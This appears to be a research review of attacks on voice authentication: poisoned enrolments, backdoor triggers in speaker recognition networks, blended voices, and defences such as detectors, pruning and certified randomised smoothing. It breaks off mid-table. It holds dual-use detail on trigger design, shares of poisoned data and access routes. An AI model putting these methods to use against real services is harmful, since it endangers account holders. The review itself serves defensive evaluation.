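Part of their evidence is a plot that reduces each embedding to a point in two dimensions. Recordings from attacked and normal accounts are thoroughly mixed on the plot, from which they conclude that simple statistics can't separate the two. However, an attacker's recordings are ordinary human speech, so they fall among other people's. The sign of an attack is a mismatch between recordings in the same account, which the plot isn't designed to measure.

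The three standard methods compared with Guardian had a similar disadvantage, because they examined embeddings one at a time. They caught between 58% and 80% of attacked accounts, with false alarm rates of 37% to 48%. When the researchers tested Guardian without pairs, it did no better, catching 35% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 32%. Much of its advantage may therefore come from comparing recordings, which a simple check would also do.

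The researchers set up such a check for another purpose. They averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs among a user's ten recordings and chose a threshold that 95% of normal accounts passed. This gives a false alarm rate of 5%, slightly below Guardian's. They then selected attackers similar enough to the victim to pass, and found that Guardian caught 27% of them. But they don't report what share of attackers passed. If only 3% did, the simple check would have caught 97% of attacks and outperformed Guardian.

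The averages from *Do Not Mimic My Voice* suggest that the check could work well. A normal account would have an average similarity of 0.66. If the attacker had replaced five of ten recordings, 25 of the 45 pairs would compare different people, and the average would fall to 0.34. In *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (2023), an ECAPA-TDNN network comparing single pairs had an equal error rate between 2.3% and 4.1%. Averaging many pairs should produce fewer errors than comparing one, although these figures come from networks other than Deep Speaker and may be better than Deep Speaker's. Genuine users who change microphones or move to a noisy room during enrolment could also fail the check.

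Comparing recordings at enrolment could help even when nobody is attacking. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Attendance-guided speaker enrollment across meetings*, studied software that builds voice profiles automatically from recorded meetings and can accidentally include the wrong person's speech. Their method keeps the three segments closest to the average of the recordings attributed to a person, and creates no profile when the evidence is weak. Keeping the closest segments would usually remove one stranger's recording out of four, but it wouldn't reliably separate two people who had contributed equally, because the average would lie between them.

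An attacker could pass any consistency check by making every recording a blend of two voices. *Voice Morphing* (2023) describes an exam candidate who enrols with such a blend so that an accomplice can pass the voice check and sit the exam. Its method needed more than half an hour of speech from each person and 8 to 10 hours of training for each blend. *VoxMorph* (Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) needs only a few seconds of speech from each person and no training.

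Krishnamurthy and Rattani blended the voices of 500 random pairs of same-gender speakers. At a threshold with a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, 60.6% of the blends made from one short clip per person matched both people. With one to two minutes of speech per person, the share rose to 67.8%, and to 97.2% at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. They used only one verification system, and a spoofing detector at enrolment might recognise the blends as synthetic. But the enrolment recordings would all be in the same blended voice, so a consistency check would not detect a second speaker.

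### Later detectors

In *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning* (2024), Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues rebuilt Guardian and reported much weaker results. They used LibriSpeech and replaced five of the ten recordings in 5% of accounts. Their version caught 55% of attacks before the final vote and 36% after it, with false alarm rates of about 0.4%.

Guardian's training in the new test may explain much of the difference. Only 5% of the training examples were attacked accounts, and Li, Baird and Lin had already found that Guardian caught just 27% of attacks when trained on a similarly small share. The new test therefore seems to have left out the balancing that made the original detector effective. The result still shows how sensitive the detector is to its training examples.

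The researchers' own detector has fewer layers and gives more weight to attacked accounts during training. Before the final vote, it caught 92% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The vote reduced the detection rate to 50%, or 68% after the researchers added artificial examples of attacked accounts. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a service deciding whether to accept an enrolment, because they are for whole accounts.

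The detector caught 99% of attacks when 0.1% of LibriSpeech's 2,334 speakers (about two people) were attackers, but only 68% when 10% (about 233 people) were. The paper doesn't state that the attackers in the test were different from those in training. If the same two people attacked accounts in both, the detector could have learned to recognise their voices, which would not help it catch a new attacker.

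Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. If 5% of accounts were attacked, a detector that caught 36% of those accounts with a false alarm rate of 0.4% would be correct about 96% of the time, but the paper reports 82%.

Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, combined a detector for mixed enrolments with one for hidden triggers. The enrolment detector splits a user's recordings into two halves and pairs recordings across them, then shifts one half by one place and pairs them again. Unlike random pairing, this uses every recording. A larger network classifies the pairs, and a majority vote decides on the account.

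The detector caught 95% of attacked accounts on LibriSpeech and 94% on VoxCeleb. Of the accounts it flagged, 76% on LibriSpeech and 68% on VoxCeleb had been attacked. These percentages would be lower if attacks were rarer than in the experiment, where the researchers tampered with about one account in 19. The results imply false alarm rates of about 1.7% on LibriSpeech and 2.5% on VoxCeleb. If one account in 10,000 were attacked, the service would have about 175 false alarms for each attack caught at the LibriSpeech rates and 260 at the VoxCeleb rates. Both are well below Guardian's 600, but investigators would still spend most of their time on genuine customers.

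The 2025 paper calls its attack more realistic than the one Guardian was built for, which it says assumes that up to half of the training data is compromised. But Li, Baird and Lin replaced half of the recordings only in the accounts they poisoned, which were 5% or 10% of the total. The 2025 experiment also replaced half of each victim's recordings, in 5% of accounts. None of these three papers tested replacing one recording in four, which would be easier for an attacker to arrange but might not open the account.

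### How an attacker could get access

Kamel and colleagues consider the assumptions behind these attacks unrealistic, because developers usually train their networks offline and keep the training data separate from customers' recordings. An outsider would have a better chance with a public dataset. *MASTERKEY* (2023) notes that some open speech datasets are intended for commercial use and that an attacker could publish a poisoned dataset or model and wait for someone to download it. But to poison 5% of the speakers in VoxCeleb2, the attacker would have to file recordings under about 300 people's names. Cruder attacks, which aim only to make a system unreliable, can require even more poisoned data. Kamel and colleagues describe one that poisoned 20% of the training data to reduce a system's accuracy from 69% to 14%. Certified defences can prove that up to a certain number of poisoned recordings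 won't change a decision, but that number may be small.

Enrolment injection requires access to only one customer's recordings. Li, Baird and Lin suggest exploiting flaws in home routers or Wi-Fi to gain this access. Encryption normally prevents an intruder from replacing files in transit, although the intruder might trick the customer into trusting a false security certificate. An intruder with that much control could perhaps steal the customer's password too, but injection would still be attractive because access to the account could outlast a change of password.

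A relative or carer who helps someone enrol could tamper with the enrolment data without breaking into the system, by answering some of the prompts in their own voice. On a shared smart speaker, this could happen by accident.

Kamel and colleagues also object to the use of ten enrolment recordings, since real systems usually take one to three. Using fewer recordings doesn't necessarily make the attack harder, because each one then has more weight. In the calculation above, the attacker's average score is 0.39 after replacing one of three recordings, compared with 0.32 after replacing one of four. If a service takes only one recording, the two voices can be mixed only if both people speak in it or the attacker submits a blend.

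Replacing every recording is simpler still, but it locks out the victim, who will probably enrol again. If a customer has never used voice login, however, an attacker who enrols in their name could have sole use of the template for a long time, and no comparison between recordings would reveal it. The defence against this is the identity check before enrolment.

Services that update templates after each login give attackers another opportunity, which Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) demonstrated with face recognition in *Biometric Backdoors*. Their attacker had one photograph of the victim and physical access to the camera, but no access to the enrolment. The attacker presented a series of altered faces, each slightly closer to the attacker's own. Each accepted face shifted the template, until the system accepted the attacker's unaltered face as well as the victim's.

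An attacker with full knowledge of the network succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten injected samples. Without that knowledge, the attacker succeeded in about 15%. Lovisotto and colleagues also developed a detector based on how the template moves with each update. Genuine changes to a face, such as new lighting or a beard, tend to move it in varying directions, while the attacker's samples keep moving it in the same direction. The detector had an equal error rate of 7% to 14% and caught more than 99% of attacks after two injections. They didn't test voices, which also vary with illness, microphones and background noise, so the error rates could be quite different for a bank that updates its customers' voice templates.

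## Laboratory experiments with backdoors hidden in models

A backdoor in a neural network can expose every account that uses the network, whereas tampering with an enrolment exposes only one. The backdoor's trigger might be a click, a quiet tone or a particular spoken sentence.

Backdoors are simplest in speaker identification, where the network matches a voice to one of the people in its training data. The attacker adds the trigger to recordings of different people and relabels them all as one person, the target. These recordings have only the trigger in common, so training links the trigger to the target. The remaining recordings keep their correct labels, and the network learns to recognise voices as usual.

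An accuracy test can miss a backdoor completely. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) added a click lasting about a fifth of a second to 0.85% of their training recordings from VoxCeleb2. When they added the click to other people's speech, an ECAPA-TDNN network classified it as the target speaker's 97.5% of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary recordings was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for a network trained on clean data. An attacker who supplies a finished model instead of poisoned data can also adjust the training until the backdoor works and the accuracy looks normal.

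### Victims who enrol after training

In verification, the attacker can't relabel recordings with the victims' names, because customers usually enrol after training and don't appear in the training data. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, first tried linking one trigger to every training speaker. In three of four tests, the trigger opened at most 2.5% of accounts. In the fourth it opened 99.5%, but the equal error rate rose from 12% to 21%. A shared trigger can match everyone only if the network gets worse at telling people apart, which is also the problem with the single voice that Zhao and colleagues tried to make acceptable everywhere.

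Zhai and colleagues therefore sorted the training speakers into 20 groups of similar voices and gave each group its own trigger, a quiet tone at a different frequency. A new customer's voice may resemble one of the groups closely enough for that group's tone to pass. The attacker doesn't know which group that is and has to play all 20 tones in turn. With 15% of the training data poisoned, the results were:

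| Network and recordings | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, poisoned | Accounts opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 5.3% | 63.5% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 15.7% | 45.0% |

These figures count an account as opened if any of the 20 tones worked. If only one tone worked on each account and the service allowed three attempts, the best result would fall from 63.5% to about 9.5%. The method may also depend on small training sets, since Fortier and colleagues report that it failed on VoxCeleb2, which has roughly ten times as many speakers as the sets used here.

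### MasterKey: one trigger for every account

*MASTERKEY* describes an attempt to open any account with a single trigger, using only poisoned training data. The trigger was a three-second spoken sentence, generated to match the average of many speakers' embeddings. A trigger near this average should disturb training less than one far from most voices. The researchers added the sentence to each training speaker's recordings, labelled as that speaker's own voice.

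They tested six verification networks, retraining them with different settings to produce 53 poisoned models. In each model they enrolled the same 310 people, none of whom were in the training data. That made 16,430 enrolled targets in all. The table shows the results when the trigger made up 15% of each training speaker's audio. The paired figures are for two training methods:

| Network | Accounts opened before poisoning | Accounts opened after poisoning | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
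|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% / 100% | 4.8% | 5.7% / 10.6% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% / 100% | 9.4% | 8.5% / 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% / 75.5% | 6.4% | 8.7% / 9.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% / 74.1% | 7.8% | 6.8% / 9.1% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% / 72.1% | 11.3% | 7.5% / 16.6% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 64.1% | 79.6% / 70.7% | 5.6% | 9.6% / 12.4% |

The paper's headline 100% success rate applies only to D-Vector and one version of VGG-M. On ECAPA-TDNN, the trigger already acted as a master voice before any poisoning, opening 64% of accounts. Poisoning raised that share by only 7 to 16 percentage points.

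The backdoor was also less well hidden than the one in Fortier and colleagues' identification test. With the second training method, the equal error rate rose on all six networks and more than doubled on two. A developer who compared each network before and after retraining would probably have noticed the increase, but might have blamed it on the quality of the new data.

Another problem is that the researchers counted any score above 0.75 as a success on every network, although each has its own equal error rate threshold. In one experiment, the trigger's average similarity to 921 people's templates was 0.92. If these are ordinary cosine similarities, the templates must also have averaged at least 0.84 with each other, because one embedding can't be that close to so many others unless they are close together. A service would need a threshold well above 0.75 to tell those people apart, and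 the trigger might open fewer accounts at that threshold.

### How much poisoned data MasterKey needs

The effect of reducing the amount of poisoned data varied by network. On D-Vector, the success rate fell from 100% to zero once the trigger made up less than 9% of each speaker's audio. ResNet-50 and AERT started at about 80% and were still at about 40% when the share was 1%. VGG-M stayed between 43% and 87.5%, but the lower figures are weak evidence of the poisoning's effect, because the trigger had opened 52% of accounts on the clean network.

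These shares are for an attacker who can add the trigger to every speaker's recordings. When fewer than 75% of the speakers were affected, the success rate on D-Vector was again zero, although VGG-M and ResNet-50 were less sensitive. In a test with 921 target accounts, poisoned data from 100 speakers gave access to 201 accounts, data from 300 to 862, and data from 400 to all of them.

To add the trigger to 15% of a collection as large as VoxCeleb2, an attacker would have to alter more than 150,000 recordings. Publishing a new dataset or model would be easier.

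### Loudspeakers and telephone calls

The results above are for audio files sent directly to the network. For the over-the-air test, the researchers played the trigger through a loudspeaker and recorded it on an iPhone from 20 centimetres to one metre away. Most success rates on four poisoned models were above 80%, and distance made little difference within that range.

The researchers also played the trigger into a phone during a call and tested the recording made at the other end. To prepare for this, they had altered the copies in the training data to sound as though they had passed through a phone line. The paper gives the success rate as 80% in one place and as an average of more than 60% in another. Without this preparation, the attack was much less effective.

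The test used a real phone call, but the researchers had no server connected to the phone network, so they fed the received audio to their own poisoned models instead of a real verification service. The test shows that a trigger can survive a phone call, which the experiments with altered login audio did not establish. It doesn't show whether the trigger would pass a spoofing detector, a serious obstacle for synthetic speech.

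### Padding, natural sounds and changed voices

Most later work has returned to identification and looked for triggers that are harder to notice. *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2023) padded the end of a recording with less than a twentieth of a second of silence or repeated audio. *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) delayed some frequencies slightly more than others, which left the speech sounding almost the same, and compared this trigger with six others. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, reproduced seven triggers, including a natural background sound and a change in the speaker's apparent emotion made with voice conversion.

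| Trigger | Tested by | Task | Training data poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice converted to another emotion | Wang and colleagues | Identification | 20% | 100% |
| Natural background sound | Wang and colleagues | Identification | 20% | 100% |
| Padding | Ye and colleagues | Identification | 10% | 99–100% |
| Padding | Xiong and colleagues | Identification | 5% | 26–83% |
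| Changed speaking speed | Xiong and colleagues | Identification | 5% | 93–100% |
| Delayed frequencies | Xiong and colleagues | Identification | 5% | 95–100% |
| 50 clicks for 50 targets | Fortier and colleagues | Identification | 17% | 66% on average |
| 20 clicks for 20 targets | Fortier and colleagues | Verification | 17% | Mostly under 20%; over 90% for some similar voices |

Padding did much worse in the second test. The smaller share of poisoned data may explain part of the difference, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single paper's success rate. Ye and colleagues say that their attack works on audio files and would need further training to work through a loudspeaker.

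The 2025 study by Fortier and colleagues provides the most useful comparison between the two tasks. In identification, one network learned to link each of 50 different clicks to a target speaker, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. When the researchers used the same click for 20 targets, the network's output was the intended speaker only 5% of the time and usually one of the other 19.

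For each victim, the verification attack linked the click to a training speaker with a similar voice. With the 20 targets from the identification test, success rates were mostly below 20%. A second test used the 20 of 1,211 enrolled speakers whose voices had the closest matches in the training data. Several of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, but others failed even though the voices were very similar. The attacker must also know the victims' voices before poisoning the data, which would be hard if the victims hadn't enrolled yet. High success rates in identification are therefore weak evidence of a threat to voice login.

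### Poisoning a detector of live speech

An attacker can also tamper with a spoofing detector's training data. The detector VoicePop checks for pops, the small bursts of breath that reach a microphone when a person says a sound like "p". Loudspeakers reproduce these pops poorly. In *SyntheticPop*, Jamdar and Belman (2025) rebuilt VoicePop and added artificial pops to 20% of the fake speech in its training data.

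Accuracy reportedly fell from 69% to 14%, but the 69% comes from a version trained on far more data. The comparable clean version was only 37.5% accurate. It accepted 61% of fake recordings and rejected 79% of genuine ones, so reversing its answers would have made it more accurate. After poisoning, it accepted 96% of the fakes and all the genuine speech.

The poisoning made a bad detector worse, but the attack apparently needs no trigger at login, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, and a test with a few known fakes would reveal the damage. The rebuilt detector also used a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, instead of a neural network. *SyntheticPop* (Jamdar, 2025), a master's project, describes a subtler version that places the pops at particular speech sounds. It reduced accuracy by 11.86% with the same share of poisoned data.

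### Repairing a suspect model

A service that has downloaded a model can try to weaken a backdoor by fine-tuning, which retrains the model on clean recordings, or by pruning, which removes the parts of the network that ordinary speech rarely activates. Mohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work on short spoken commands, with a trigger that combines raised pitch and a high tone. After pruning, the attack still succeeded about 65% of the time. For fine-tuning, they give a success rate of 45% in one place and 65% in another. These results don't come from speaker verification, but they suggest that adapting a downloaded model to a service's own customers may not remove a backdoor.

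Pruning did no better against padding. Ye and colleagues had to remove more than 90% of the neurons in the last layer before the attack weakened much, and by then the network had become much worse at recognising speakers.

Filtering the audio can reduce accuracy on ordinary speech more than it weakens a backdoor trigger. Xiong and colleagues removed the frequencies above 3,400 hertz, roughly as a traditional phone line does. Accuracy on ordinary speech fell below 14% on two networks, while the trigger still worked more than 96% of the time. A network trained on phone calls would handle filtered speech better, but these results give no reason to expect a phone line to block this trigger.

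### Screening recordings for triggers

Mohammadi and colleagues instead search recordings for the raised pitch and high tone. Their system reduced the attack's success rate to 4% on LibriSpeech, 11% on VoxCeleb and 15% on the two combined. The baseline rate of 95% to 100% again comes from the earlier work on spoken commands. The first stage flagged 28 of about 940 normal VoxCeleb accounts and set aside another 59 for manual review. The system looks for one kind of trigger, so it would probably miss a click or a MasterKey sentence.

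STEP makes fewer assumptions. It mixes each recording with other people's speech, which should change the network's answer unless a trigger is controlling it. It also makes small changes to the recording, such as adding noise or echo, which should not change the answer unless they damage a trigger. STEP treats an unexpected result in either test as suspicious. It needs only the network's decisions, but it has to run the network about 26 extra times for each recording.

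STEP's equal error rate averaged 4.5% over the seven triggers in speaker identification. STRIP, an older method that only mixes recordings, averaged 13.5%, and three other detectors did no better than guessing. In speaker verification, STEP's rate was 1.2% against the tone triggers used by Zhai and colleagues. But a rate of 4.5% would mean 45,000 false alarms in a million ordinary logins. The tests also didn't include MasterKey, whose trigger is a whole sentence rather than a sound added to someone else's speech.

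A developer can screen training data by looking for a separate cluster of unusual recordings, which is a standard method. In the MasterKey experiments, this found all the poisoned recordings made with Zhai and colleagues' technique, but at most 28% of those made with MasterKey, which sit among normal voices. The researchers then removed every recording very close to the average of the whole dataset. This caught all 50 triggers among 2,550 recordings and removed no genuine speech. However, they knew where their trigger would be, and an attacker who knew about the check could move the trigger away from the average.

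A service could also compare each login with a set of unrelated templates, as researchers have suggested for master voices. A MasterKey trigger should match many of them, although *MASTERKEY* does not report testing this.

### How exposed are live services?

A service that trains its own network on recordings it has collected is the least exposed to backdoors. One that buys recordings must trust the seller, and one that downloads a model must trust everyone who trained or altered it. Checking that a file matches the publisher's original detects later tampering, but not a backdoor the publisher added or missed.

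*MASTERKEY* notes that almost all commercial providers keep their models secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which services are at risk. Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in their own copies of networks, and their evidence for the threat comes from these experiments, not from a documented attack against a live service. A real attack could be hard to recognise, because the service's records would show an ordinary successful login.

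## Mathematical certificates against altered audio, synthetic speech and poisoned data

A laboratory test of a defence covers only the attacks that the testers tried. In the experiments with altered audio, a vocoder seemed an almost perfect defence until the attacker had a copy of it. A certificate proves that no change below a stated size can alter a particular decision, whatever method the attacker uses. Researchers have produced certificates for identifying speakers, and a weaker statistical guarantee for spoofing detectors. So far these cover only changes much quieter than those in the published attacks, and most don't apply to the decision a bank makes at login, which is whether the speaker is who they claim to be.

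### How random noise leads to a proof

Randomised smoothing, the usual method, doesn't require access to the network's internals. The software makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer as the decision. The noise follows a bell curve, and its standard deviation *σ* sets how much it typically changes each measurement.

Suppose the network gives its most common answer on a share *p* of the noisy copies. An attacker who adds a change *δ* to the recording shifts every copy by *δ* as well. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out which network would lose its majority soonest. It is one whose two answers meet at a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. For that network, only the noise in the direction of *δ* matters, and the boundary lies *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from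 the original recording. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of the bell curve lies. The majority changes only when *δ* is long enough to reach the boundary. Every other network holds out at least as long, so the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The radius is about *σ* if 84% of the noisy copies agree and 2*σ* if 97.7% agree. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each measurement, so an attacker can concentrate a change of a given length in a few measurements or spread it over all of them. Cohen and colleagues also proved that *p* alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

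The software has to estimate *p* from a sample. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the true share could be slightly below 100%. To keep the risk of a false certificate to 0.1%, the software uses the share at which a unanimous result would occur only 0.1% of the time:

$$p^{10{,}000} = 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.99931 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = 3.2\,\sigma$$

With *σ* = 0.0025, the radius is 0.008, the largest that any recording can reach with 10,000 copies, however clear the voice. More copies raise this limit slowly, and even a million unanimous copies would raise it only to 4.35*σ*. Louder noise raises the radius in direct proportion, but the network must still recognise the voice through it. Cohen and colleagues found the same trade-off with photographs. They certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at a radius of 3, where the louder noise had also reduced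 ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that accepts a cloned voice as the customer's can have a valid certificate for that wrong answer.

### Certificates for identifying speakers

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, adapted the method to speaker embeddings. They average the embeddings of the noisy copies and find the enrolled speaker whose template is nearest to that average, *g*. With *c*₁ as the nearest template and *c*₂ as the second nearest, the certified radius is

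$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\phi), \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g\cdot(c_1-c_2)}{2\,\|c_1-c_2\|}$$

When the two templates are equally near, *φ* is one half and the radius is zero. Suppose the average embedding has a similarity of 0.70 with the nearest template and 0.35 with the second nearest, and the two templates have a similarity of 0.5 with each other. Then *φ* is 0.675 and the radius is 0.45*σ*. An earlier formula for embeddings, from *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022), would give 0.44*σ*. Both are far below the 3.2*σ* that a unanimous vote can reach. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary smoothing gave larger radii in their tests, but their method doesn't need a network that outputs a probability for each speaker.

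They tested two networks, ECAPA-TDNN and one from a toolkit called Pyannote. By default they enrolled 1,118 VoxCeleb speakers with five recordings each, then tried to identify three-second recordings from 118 speakers. The noise level was 0.01, and each certificate used up to 100,000 noisy copies:

| | ECAPA-TDNN | Pyannote |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers correctly identified, no smoothing | 95.0% | 88.3% |
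| Equal error rate, no smoothing | 0.34% | 1.17% |
| Equal error rate, smoothed | 0.89% | 1.40% |
| Computing time | 120 seconds | 30 seconds |

The times are apparently for one recording. The paper plots certified accuracy, the share of recordings both correctly identified and certified, against the radius. At the default noise level, most of the curves extend only to a radius of about 0.004. A change of that size, spread evenly over three seconds of speech, moves each measurement by about 0.00002, which is less than the smallest step in an ordinary 16-bit recording (0.00003).

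The attacks make much larger changes. Joshi and colleagues defeated an undefended network with changes of up to 0.001 per measurement, which can have a length of 0.22 over three seconds, or 55 times 0.004. Korzh and colleagues also attacked their own networks and found that the networks withstood much larger changes than the certificates covered, but they note that a stronger attack might have succeeded with smaller changes. The true limit for a recording lies between its certified radius and the smallest change that has fooled the network.

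The certificates themselves have two weaknesses. The first is the chance of error. The software estimates the distance to every template, and each estimate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. By the paper's own formula, the chance that at least one of the estimates behind a certificate is wrong could be as high as

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1{,}119} = 67\%$$

The real rate is probably far lower, because the estimates are cautious. Allowing each estimate only a one-in-a-million chance of error would reduce the limit to about 0.1%. This should barely reduce the certified accuracy, which hardly changed when the researchers varied the allowed chance of error.

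The second weakness is in the proof, which Korzh and colleagues give in full in a longer version of the paper. The proof shows that the nearest template stays nearer than the second nearest, but doesn't rule out a third template becoming nearer than both. That could happen if the second template is very similar to the first and the third lies in a different direction. Calculating a radius for each template other than the nearest, and keeping the smallest radius, would fix this.

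Korzh and colleagues knew of no earlier provable results for speaker recognition, but *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) had already reported certified radii for identifying 1,172 LibriSpeech speakers. Its method first classified the speaker as male or female, then chose among speakers of that gender. For women, this raised the average radius from 0.12 to 0.26 at a noise level of 0.025. A radius of 0.26 is about ten times the noise level, and confirming it would take more than 10<sup>24</sup> noisy copies, all classified the same way. The figures therefore appear to rest on estimated probabilities instead of proven lower limits. The method also added noise to processed features, so its radii aren't comparable with radii for the sound itself.

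### What a certificate for login would need

A login is a verification decision, which certificates for identification don't cover. A stranger's recording always has a nearest customer, even when its score is far below the threshold. Certifying that this customer stays nearest doesn't show whether the bank would let the stranger in. Korzh and colleagues state that their method can't be applied directly to speaker verification, because it needs two templates to compare.

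Smoothing in its original form needs only two possible answers, which can be "accept" and "refuse". The service would keep the template and the threshold fixed, add noise to the login recording, and have the network accept or refuse each noisy copy. If the network refused all 10,000 copies of a stranger's recording, no change to the recording shorter than 3.2*σ* could make the network accept a majority of its noisy copies.

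The service, though, receives only the altered recording. It can compensate by requiring more than a simple majority, accepting a login only if the certified radius for "accept" is greater than *r*. A simple majority would then also accept every recording within *r* of the one received. An attacker limited to changes of length *r* can therefore get in only if a simple majority would have accepted the original recording.

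For *r* = 2*σ*, at least 97.7% of the noisy copies, plus a small allowance for sampling error, would have to pass. Some genuine callers would pass a simple majority vote but miss this threshold, so the service would need to remeasure its false rejection rate under the stricter rule.

The service could instead average the similarity scores of the noisy copies, but the radius would usually be smaller. Cohen and colleagues cite a general result that covers this case. If the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with an average of *a* and a threshold of *b*, the radius is

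$$R = \sigma\,\big|\Phi^{-1}(a)-\Phi^{-1}(b)\big|$$

If a stranger's similarity is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the rescaled values are 0.55 and 0.75. The radius is then 0.55*σ*, about a sixth of the radius from a unanimous vote.

Voting would also be slow. If computing time is proportional to the number of copies, 10,000 copies would take 3 to 12 seconds, based on the times Korzh and colleagues reported. That is about as long as it takes to speak the login phrase, and the service would have to repeat the computation at every login.

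Even this version would leave the attacker free to choose the starting recording. If a clone of the customer's voice passes unaltered, a limit on the size of alterations doesn't stop it. The certificate also depends on the template being genuine, so it doesn't protect against tampering with the enrolment.

### How loud is a certified change?

A radius of 0.008 means little without knowing how loud the recording is. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, convert it to a signal-to-noise ratio:

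$$\text{certified level} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|}{R}$$

Here ‖*x*‖ is the length of the recording *x*, measured in the same way as the length of a change. The lowest levels are the strongest certificates, because they cover the loudest changes. Park and colleagues tested networks that recognise spoken keywords or environmental sounds, using 10,000 noisy copies per certificate:

| Noise level *σ* | Median radius | Keywords, 1 second | Environmental sounds, 5 seconds |
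|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.008 | 84.0 dB | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.016 | 78.0 dB | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 71.9 dB | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.064 | 65.9 dB | 72.9 dB |

The 7-decibel gap between the two columns comes entirely from the length of the recordings, because the same radius is a smaller fraction of a longer recording.

Every median radius in the table is 3.2*σ*, the largest that can be certified with 10,000 copies. The radii therefore depend more on the number of copies and the chosen noise levels than on the limits of the networks. On keywords, the networks correctly classified and certified about 92% of recordings at every noise level, so louder noise might have produced stronger certificates.

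By the same formula, the radius of 0.004 in the speaker identification tests corresponds to about 69 decibels, assuming the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05.

The published attacks on speaker recognition are louder than the changes certified in the table. FakeBob's digital attack had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 32 decibels, so its changes were about 2,700 times as powerful as the largest median certificate allows. The SincNet attack by Li and colleagues would exceed every certified level in the table even at the reported 57 decibels. The comparison is rough because recognising a keyword is a different task from recognising a speaker.

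To certify a three-second recording against a change as loud as FakeBob's, using 10,000 noisy copies, the service would have to add noise more than three times as powerful as the speech. The network would also have to give the same answer on every copy. In the test by Joshi and colleagues, noise had already made verification too inaccurate for a bank.

A system can tolerate more noise if each copy is cleaned before it reaches the network. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. The certificate remains valid because the proof can treat the cleaner and the network as one system. On spoken commands, certified accuracy was over 5% higher than with the other methods tested. Running a diffusion model on thousands of copies would make each login even slower.

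### Noise in the wrong place

Adding noise to a sound wave produces a proof that covers changes to the wave. Many researchers add the noise later, to the grid of frequency energies, and the proof then covers only changes to the grid. In tests on environmental sounds, Park and colleagues certified 68.4% of recordings with noise on the grid and 65.5% with noise on the wave, but these percentages describe different guarantees. The grid usually holds the logarithm of each energy, so a very quiet sound in a nearly silent frequency band can change the grid greatly. An attacker who alters the sound could therefore leave the certified region with a change nobody would hear.

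Processing applied after the noise is added can also affect the certificate. Many programs clip audio, cutting off anything beyond −1 and 1. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy copies, the certified share of keywords fell from 92% to 80%, and the total change to the recording became about 270 times as large as the noise alone. The proof still holds, but it applies to the clipping and network together instead of the network alone. The effect was so large because the researchers had scaled their recordings to levels that imply an average amplitude of 1, so clipping removed much of the sound itself. Clipping would have less effect in a service that uses a more ordinary volume.

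A bank can add noise only to the audio it receives. On a phone call, an attacker's change to the audio first passes through a codec, which may shrink or enlarge it. The certificate would cover the difference between the original and altered recordings as they reach the bank, not as they leave the attacker's phone.

### Bounding a spoofing detector's errors

No radius applies to a voice clone, so Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) try to put an upper limit on how often a spoofing detector mistakes a generator's output for human speech. Their method, PV-VASM, described in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, generates thousands of random samples and calculates the limit from the detector's scores.

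Let *Z* be the detector's estimated probability that a clone is human. The detector makes a mistake when *Z* is above one half. For any positive number *t*,

$$\Pr[Z > \tfrac12] \;\le\; \text{average of } e^{\,t(Z-1/2)}$$

This works because the expression on the right is greater than 1 for every mistake and never negative, so its average is at least as large as the error rate. The software tries many values of *t* and keeps the one that gives the lowest limit. It also splits the samples into groups and takes the highest group average, which it doubles for cloned speech as a safety margin.

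Kushnir and colleagues tested a detector built on wav2vec 2.0, with 5,000 clones behind each limit. They then retrained it on some of each generator's output and tested it again:

| Cloning program | Limit below 5% | Limit below 10% | Limit below 30% | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
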